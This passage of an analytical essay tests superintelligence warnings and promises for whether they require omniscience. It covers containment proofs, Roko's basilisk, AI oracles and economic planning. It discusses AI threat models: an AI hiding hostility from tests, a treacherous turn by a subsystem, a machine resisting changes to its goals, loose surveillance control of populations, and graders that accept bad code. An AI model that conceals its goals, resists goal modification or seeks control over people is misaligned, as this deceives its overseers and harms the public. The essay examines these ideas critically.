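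Other examples sound like prophecy but require much less than omniscience. Danaher quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might accept its own destruction because it had calculated that the programmers would build another with similar goals. Programmers tend to reuse old work, so this could be a sensible bet. People make similar bets when they resign from a committee expecting an ally to get the seat.

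A plan can be much more likely to succeed if the planner keeps monitoring it and corrects failures. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success, and one failure ruins it. The whole plan works with probability 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. If the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens one time in 400. The plan then works about 90 percent of the time, even though the planner's forecasts are no better.

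East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and many more informers. It helped keep the government in power for four decades by watching people and reacting to what they did. It couldn't predict each citizen's life, and it did not stop the crowds of 1989. An AI could watch far more people, so lasting and oppressive control is a serious prospect. But the control would be loose and would take continual effort.

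### Goals that never change

According to Häggström, almost any sufficiently intelligent AI would try to preserve its ultimate goal. If you love your children, you won't take a pill that would make you stop caring about them, even if you would be content afterward. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would similarly resist a change to that goal, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

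But a machine that tries to preserve its goal may still fail. To be sure of success when it rewrites itself, it would have to know that each new version still has the old goal and will pursue it in every situation. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general that a successor with the same axioms reasons correctly, and no method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike.

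*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another way an AI could fail. An AI that searches for a subsystem to do part of its work may end up with one that has goals of its own. The subsystem could behave well during the search and pursue those goals later, making the AI the victim of a treacherous turn.

A goal could still survive unchanged. A machine might rewrite only the parts of itself that don't contain its goal, or it might be lucky. But it has no guarantee that covers every possible rewrite.

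The warning doesn't depend on a guarantee that a machine will keep its goal whenever it rewrites itself. If the goal has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 99 percent chance of surviving ten, and ten might be enough to make the machine dangerous. The chance falls to about 37 percent after a thousand rewrites, but a change from making paperclips to making staples would not make the machine any safer for us.

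### Proof that nobody can contain it

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued from Turing's halting problem that strict containment is impossible in principle. They generously assumed that programmers could define harm precisely and write perfect safety rules. Their proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can tell, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people.
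2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. So Harm could tell whether any program halts. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but the people guarding the machine are the ones who would need impossible knowledge, because they would have to judge every program without error. The paper's definition of containment also requires them to let every harmless program run, so a guard who blocked every program would fail, even though no dangerous program would ever run.

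People who build a superintelligence need to know whether that particular program is safe, and the proof doesn't settle this. Suppose T only counts upward forever. The program built from it in step 2 contains instructions to harm people, but you can easily prove that those instructions never run.

Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can prove programs correct in restricted classes, such as train scheduling. They think a superintelligence would be too general for this, because its programming language could express any computation and its input would be the state of the world. But a program can be proved correct even if its language is completely general. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, written in several thousand lines of the general-purpose language C, meets its specification.

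The paper also illustrates the difficulty with *busy beavers*, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the champion. About 40 other programs that behaved irregularly seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group settled every remaining case and confirmed the champion with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

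Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the result more directly. He argues that Rice's theorem about program behavior can't in general settle whether people could determine that a machine has a given trait. He thinks a proof may well be possible for certain traits of certain systems, such as letting people switch them off.

More recent work has the same gap between claims about every system and claims about a particular one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify safe behavior over all possible inputs, and from Gödel's theorem that some safe machines can't be proved safe within a given framework. Engineers could respond by choosing a different machine. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is also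 consistent with a rulebook that certifies some safe programs.

A practical version of the warning does not depend on the theorem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI that would combine a model of the world, a definition of safety and a program that checks the proof. If the model of the world is wrong, the AI may be dangerous even with a flawless proof. Nobody has proved a large language model harmless, and a company in a hurry may release one without such a proof.

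### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a future AI that would punish people who had known it might exist and hadn't helped build it. He suggested that even a benevolent AI might do this, because fear of punishment would have made people build it sooner, and it could then have helped more of them. If the offenders had died, it could punish copies of them. Anyone who had never heard the argument was safe, since a threat can't motivate people who don't know about it. Readers therefore named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a look. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. He later said he hadn't thought the argument was right.

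The basilisk argument resembles a wager that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal proposed in the seventeenth century. Pascal argued that believers in God give up little and may gain infinite happiness, so a sensible gambler would try to believe. With the basilisk, let *p* be the chance that an AI punishes people who didn't help, *H* the harm it would do you, and *c* what you would lose by helping. If *H* is enormous, *pH* can exceed *c* even when *p* is tiny.

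The usual objection to Pascal is that another god might reward different people. In the same way, some future AI might punish people who *did* help, perhaps because it disapproves of giving in to blackmail. If the chance of that is *q*, and the harm is the same, helping is worthwhile only if

(p − q) × H > c

A huge *H* is no use to you unless you know which of the two chances is larger. Unlike the existence of Pascal's God, the basilisk's existence also depends on how people bet, because nobody will build it if enough people ignore it.

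To punish people who have died, the AI would need exact copies of them. Babbage thought the air kept a record of every word, and a machine with Laplacean knowledge might read such a record. But some of the light and heat that left Earth in 2010 is now far out in space, and no machine built later can catch up with it. The AI could make an imitation of you from your old emails, but it isn't clear why you should fear for the imitation more than for a stranger.

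Punishing the living would be much easier, since it requires only the kind of records dictators already keep. The greater difficulty is explaining why the AI would punish anyone. Once it exists, punishment can't make people have built it sooner. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if people in the past could tell whether the AI would do so, and acted accordingly. They would have to predict a particular choice by a mind far cleverer than theirs, decades before anyone built it. If they can only guess, their guess will be the same whatever the AI eventually decides, so it gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

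A spiteful AI might punish people for no gain, and it wouldn't need omniscience to do so. But then you have no special reason to expect it to punish the people who didn't help.

### Verdicts

In this table, a warning "stands" if it needs no impossible knowledge. It may still be false.

| Warning | What the extreme version needs | What is enough for a weaker version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI could hide its hostility | An AI that never mistakes a test for real use and can hide from every instrument | Recognizing many tests, and planning | "Tests may miss it" stands. "No test could reveal it" fails. |
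| Humanity would lose a conflict | Knowing the outcome in advance | Better planning, with enough resources | Stands as a risk, though not as a certainty. |
| An AI could control people or history exactly | Laplacean knowledge | Good forecasts and constant correction | Exact control fails. Loose control stands. |
| An AI would keep its goals perfectly | A guarantee covering every rewrite | Goals that last long enough to do harm | The guarantee fails. The danger stands. |
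| Nobody can contain a superintelligence | People who can judge every program without error | Engineers who fail to prove one particular program safe | The proof doesn't support the conclusion. The practical worry stands. |
| Roko's basilisk will punish you for not helping | Exact copies of the dead, and people who can foresee the AI's choice | Ordinary records and a spiteful AI | Fails as a reason to help. |

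## Which promises about superintelligence need omniscience

Someone who dismisses Roko's basilisk may still expect a superintelligence to answer any question or bring back the dead. The four-step test applies to these hopes as well as to fears.

### An oracle for any question

An oracle would be an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Suppose you ask it three:

- Which two prime numbers multiply to give this 300-digit number?
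- How many hairs did Julius Caesar have on his head when he died?
- What method tells you, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop?

The question about primes is merely hard. The answer follows from the number, and you can check it by multiplying. Faster computers or a cleverer method would help.

Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died in 44 BC, but nobody counted them before mourners burned his body. The oracle could lower its estimate after reading in Suetonius that Caesar combed his hair forward to cover a bald patch. It could not work out the exact number, however long it thought, because the evidence is gone.

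The question about programs is the halting problem, and no such method exists. The oracle might still settle any particular program you showed it.

Turing brought the word "oracle" into this subject in 1939, when he imagined a device that could answer questions no program can. He said of its nature only that "it cannot be a machine". His earlier argument about ordinary programs also applies to programs that can consult the oracle, so the oracle can't tell, for every such program, whether it will stop. Answering that would take a stronger oracle, and answering it for programs that consult the stronger oracle would take one stronger still.

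Nguyen (2024), in *The Incompleteness of Central Planning*, points out that problems no computer can solve far outnumber those a computer can. You could list every possible program, shortest first, because each is a finite text. But Cantor's diagonal argument shows that you can't list every endless column of yes-or-no answers, so most of these columns have no program that produces them. This limits the oracle less than it seems to, because you could list every possible English question in the same way as the programs, so most of the columns answer questions that nobody could ask. A computer can also handle some tasks that never end. Nguyen mentions the decimals of π, but a program can work out any digit you want.

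A more modest oracle would answer as well as its evidence and computing time allow, and state its confidence in each answer. If it gave a thousand separate answers with 70 percent confidence, about 700 should be right. This doesn't require omniscience, and such an oracle might be the best adviser anyone has ever had. But it would fairly often answer "I don't know". Customers who want an answer to everything might prefer a rival system that makes things up, which would seem omniscient but be much less useful.

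### An economy run by a machine

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the board could never get the information, because much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which truck is about to drive home half empty. Hayek thought prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

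Making the planner more intelligent doesn't answer this objection, because the difficulty is in collecting the knowledge. The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar point in July 2026, when it described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by people who gained it through their work. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the passage approvingly and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

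Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and by letting the head office process far more data. The first of these changes began before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

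Their model describes something like a chain of *N* cafés whose headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the payoff from extra effort, and let α be the share of that payoff that a local manager could get without headquarters. If the cafés are alike and headquarters can obtain the local knowledge, central ownership is certain to do better when

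λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the payoff about twelvefold to meet this condition if headquarters can follow only ten cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a gain of just over 20 percent is enough. But if the managers' local knowledge can't be passed on, then under the same model it is better to leave them in charge of the cafés, as Hayek would have expected.

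The dispute is largely about how much local knowledge can be transferred to a central decision-maker. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but maintains that Hayek's argument still holds. Even Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, since unusual cases leave little data and distant controllers react late. A Mars rover, for example, can't wait for instructions from Earth whenever there is a rock in its way.

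Some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist yet. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI shut in a datacenter couldn't work out what a market would reveal, because people's choices create the information. You may not know what you would pay for a new kind of cheese until you have tasted it and seen the prices of the other cheeses. A planner could put the cheese on sale and see what people buy. Lange had suggested a similar method, in which a board raised prices when goods ran short and lowered them when goods piled up. An AI could do this faster and for more products, but like a shopkeeper, it would still be learning what people want by trial and error.

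Hayek's second argument, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), was about minds in general. He claimed that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects. A plank has one length, but a machine that sorts planks has to respond differently to many lengths. If objects differ in ten yes-or-no properties, each object has only ten answers, but the sorter must be able to tell apart 2^10, or 1,024, kinds. Hayek thought that explaining something meant building a model of it, which is an elaborate kind of classifying, so he concluded that no brain could fully explain itself.

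He also used the example of a calculator that can display only one digit. It can add 25 different pairs of unequal digits, from 0 + 1 to 4 + 5, and display the sums, but it can't display 25, the number of such pairs.

In a 1962 essay, "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility", Hayek suggested that his claim might follow from Cantor's theorem, which he took to mean that there are always more classes than things to classify, but he did "not feel competent to attempt" the proof. The proof would have been difficult, because a mind can explain itself without using every possible class of things. Hayek's general rule seems to be wrong, since a self-printing program contains a complete description of its own text without being more complex than itself. *Granice wyjaśnienia* (2013), a Polish article on the argument, broadly accepts his reasoning but finds that it rests on very strong assumptions. The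 limits on memory and self-prediction do support part of his conclusion, that no brain could predict its own workings in every detail.

Even if the rule were right, it wouldn't show that machines can't replace markets. Hayek thought that people might one day build a machine that could predict how a human brain will act, much as they build calculators whose results they can't foresee. But a machine that planned an economy would struggle to predict it, because the economy would include the planner itself and everyone else's machines. If it announced tomorrow's price of copper, traders' AIs would act on the announcement tonight, which could change the price.

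Nguyen makes a stronger claim, that a planner couldn't compute the best plan even with perfect data, because there may be no algorithm for finding it. The number of equations is less of an obstacle than it once was. Vilfredo Pareto counted 70,699 for a society of 100 people and 700 goods, and computers now routinely solve bigger systems. Robert Murphy argued in 2006 that planners couldn't even list all the relevant prices, because there are as many as there are points on a line. Allin Cottrell and his colleagues answered that anyone could list the conceivable goods and their prices, even if the list never ended. Nguyen replies that a problem can be uncomputable even if you can list its parts.

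That is true, but a planner doesn't need the best possible plan, only one better than what people have now. Markets don't find the best possible plan either. Nguyen could answer that people solve problems no machine can, but nobody has shown that they do. An AI might therefore run a large part of an economy well. Whether anyone should let it is a separate question, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

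### Bringing back the dead

Ray Kurzweil's father, a conductor and pianist, died in 1970. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's letters, music and photographs, and hopes an AI will use them to recreate him. Tipler's Omega Point would resurrect everyone who ever lived by extracting information about them from the light they gave off or reflected.

Both hopes depend on how much of the past is still on record. Suppose two switches control a lamp, and the lamp lights only when both are on. You come home and find it dark. The statement "A is on and B is on" is false, and three pasts fit:

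| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Dark |
| Off | On | Dark |
| Off | Off | Dark |

Thinking harder about the lamp can't tell you which of the three pasts is right. If a neighbor remembers that A was on, only one past is left, so a good detective can sometimes recover what seemed lost. But thirty such dark lamps, with no neighbor who remembers anything about them, leave 3^30 possible pasts, or about 206 trillion.

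The position of the switches has left other traces, such as slightly different patterns of heat in the wires. Many physicists think physical processes never completely destroy information. But the heat soon spreads into the air and the walls, and some of it escapes into space as radiation, out of reach. Tipler's collapsing universe would bring such radiation back together, so his theory needs the collapse to resurrect the dead as well as to supply his computer with energy.

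As a fallback, he suggested that a computer with unlimited power could simulate every possible human being, including everyone who ever lived. This gets around the missing records, but the simulations would also include a vast number of people who never existed, with no way to pick out the real ones. Similarly, a library of every possible book would contain your grandmother's lost diary, but also billions of versions in which she married somebody else, and you couldn't tell from the books which was hers.

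An exact copy of a particular dead person would require either records of nearly everything about them or something close to Laplacean knowledge. A thousand two-page letters contain roughly 30 million bits of text, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Much of what a brain contains is common to all of us, and DNA would supply more, but neither would show what your grandmother thought about on the train in 1956 and never told anyone. If her brain were well preserved, though, traces of those thoughts might still be readable.

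Making a likeness takes much less knowledge. An AI trained on the letters could use her favorite expressions and get the family jokes right. Her relatives could spot its mistakes only about things they remembered themselves, so it might seem to know her whole life. Kurzweil has argued that a recreation could be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived, since people change. That is reasonable for a likeness, but a machine can't fulfill a promise that the dead man himself will wake up by matching what his son remembers.

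### A machine that knows right from wrong

People who expect a superintelligence to settle moral questions usually assume that a mind that knew enough would also be good. The philosopher Richard Swinburne has defended a version of this about God. In outline:

1. Some actions really are better than others, whatever anybody thinks.
2. An omniscient being knows which ones.
3. Anyone who sees that an action is better has a reason to do it.
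4. A perfectly free being acts on its reasons, because no craving or habit pulls it the other way.
5. So a being that is omniscient and perfectly free always does what is good.

The argument needs only knowledge of every moral truth and the facts that bear on it, rather than total omniscience. It also needs perfect freedom. A person can know that they should call their mother and not do it out of laziness. An AI has whatever goals its training gave it, and these could likewise keep it from acting on its moral knowledge.

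Danaher has some sympathy with a similar idea about machines. He writes that if there are moral truths anyone could verify, a more intelligent being should be more likely to discover them and act on them. But a being could discover moral truths without acting on them, just as a con man may understand exactly why his victim deserves better and still cheat him.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that intelligence can go with almost any goal, implies that a machine could answer ethical questions perfectly and still have the goal of making paperclips. The disagreement is about whether you can sincerely believe that something is wrong and not care at all. Some philosophers say you can't, and that a person who doesn't care has only learned what other people *call* wrong. Even if they are right, a machine could learn what we call wrong and predict our reactions perfectly without having any moral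 beliefs to act on. On either view, intelligence alone doesn't ensure that a machine will be good. Swinburne and Bostrom could both be right, since Swinburne's God has a freedom that Bostrom's machine may lack.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but you know the diamond is in box B. You give him box B because he would want it if he knew what you know. The AI would act on people's improved wishes where they agree and hold back where they conflict.

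The proposal gives authority to better-informed versions of us rather than to the machine. "Knew more" is a matter of degree. Fred's case takes only one fact, while it would be impossible for the AI to work out what you would want if you knew everything. The harder problem is that there may be no single answer, because people's opinions can depend on what they hear first. Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, and if the order matters, you could end up with any of several sets of values, each of them what you would want if you knew those ten facts.

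Checking the machine's work is also difficult. A doctor earns trust because patients recover, and a machine could earn it the same way on the factual side of a moral question, such as whether a charity's mosquito nets save lives. The obvious test for the moral side, whether people who took the machine's advice were later glad they had, is unreliable because a sufficiently persuasive machine could make them glad of almost anything.

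A superintelligence might be well worth listening to on moral questions. It could point out a consequence you had missed, or an inconsistency between how you treat dogs and how you treat pigs, and you could judge the point for yourself. But people who let it judge for them need a reason beyond the extent of its knowledge to trust its goals.

### Finishing science

"Solving science" could mean learning every scientific fact or finding the laws that explain them. To illustrate the difference, Hayek wrote that we may completely understand how waves form on water and still probably never predict the shape of a particular wave at one spot on the ocean. A machine could in principle find all the basic laws of physics without being omniscient about anything else. It might never be certain that it had found them all, since a later experiment could always contradict its laws.

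Getting that far would also require experiments to test the ideas. If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the untested ones pile up.

Science can speed up even as the list of untested ideas grows. For example, a laboratory might think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, so that its backlog grows by two. If AI doubles the ideas to 20 and raises the tests to 12, the backlog grows by eight a month, although the laboratory is testing 50 percent more than before. If AI can also pick out the promising ideas, so that one test in three succeeds instead of one in ten, the laboratory goes from 0.8 discoveries a month to four, a fivefold increase, even though testing is still the bottleneck.

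It would go faster still if machines could also do the checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Checking is difficult even in programming, where it is comparatively easy to automate. Reed reports that in one widely used test of coding ability, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that used such graders to improve itself would get better at passing their checks, but only part of that gain would be better programming.

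Mathematics depends much less on experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there. A new Alzheimer's drug still has to be tested in patients who decline over years, and Amodei's list of limits implies that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for the results. It could shorten the wait by finding an early blood marker that predicts who will get worse, but researchers would first have to follow patients long enough to confirm that the marker is reliable.

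### Verdicts

As with the warnings, a promise "stands" if it needs no impossible knowledge. Nobody may ever keep it.

| Promise | What the extreme version needs | What is enough for a weaker version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle will answer any question | Total omniscience | Good use of the available evidence, and honesty about doubt | "Any question" fails. A superb adviser stands. |
| An AI will plan the economy perfectly | Knowledge of everyone's circumstances and of wishes they haven't formed yet | Plenty of data, and constant trial and error | The perfect plan fails. Running much of an economy well stands. |
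| An AI will bring back the dead | Nearly complete records of each person, or Laplacean knowledge | Letters, recordings and relatives' memories | Exact copies of everyone fail. Likenesses stand. |
| An AI will be a moral authority because it knows so much | Knowledge of every moral truth, and freedom from any goal that conflicts with it | Better facts, and reasons that people can judge for themselves | Knowledge alone doesn't justify deference. Useful advice stands. |
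| An AI will solve all of science | Every scientific truth, including those nobody has tested | Better hypotheses, and faster experiments | "All" fails. Much faster discovery stands. |
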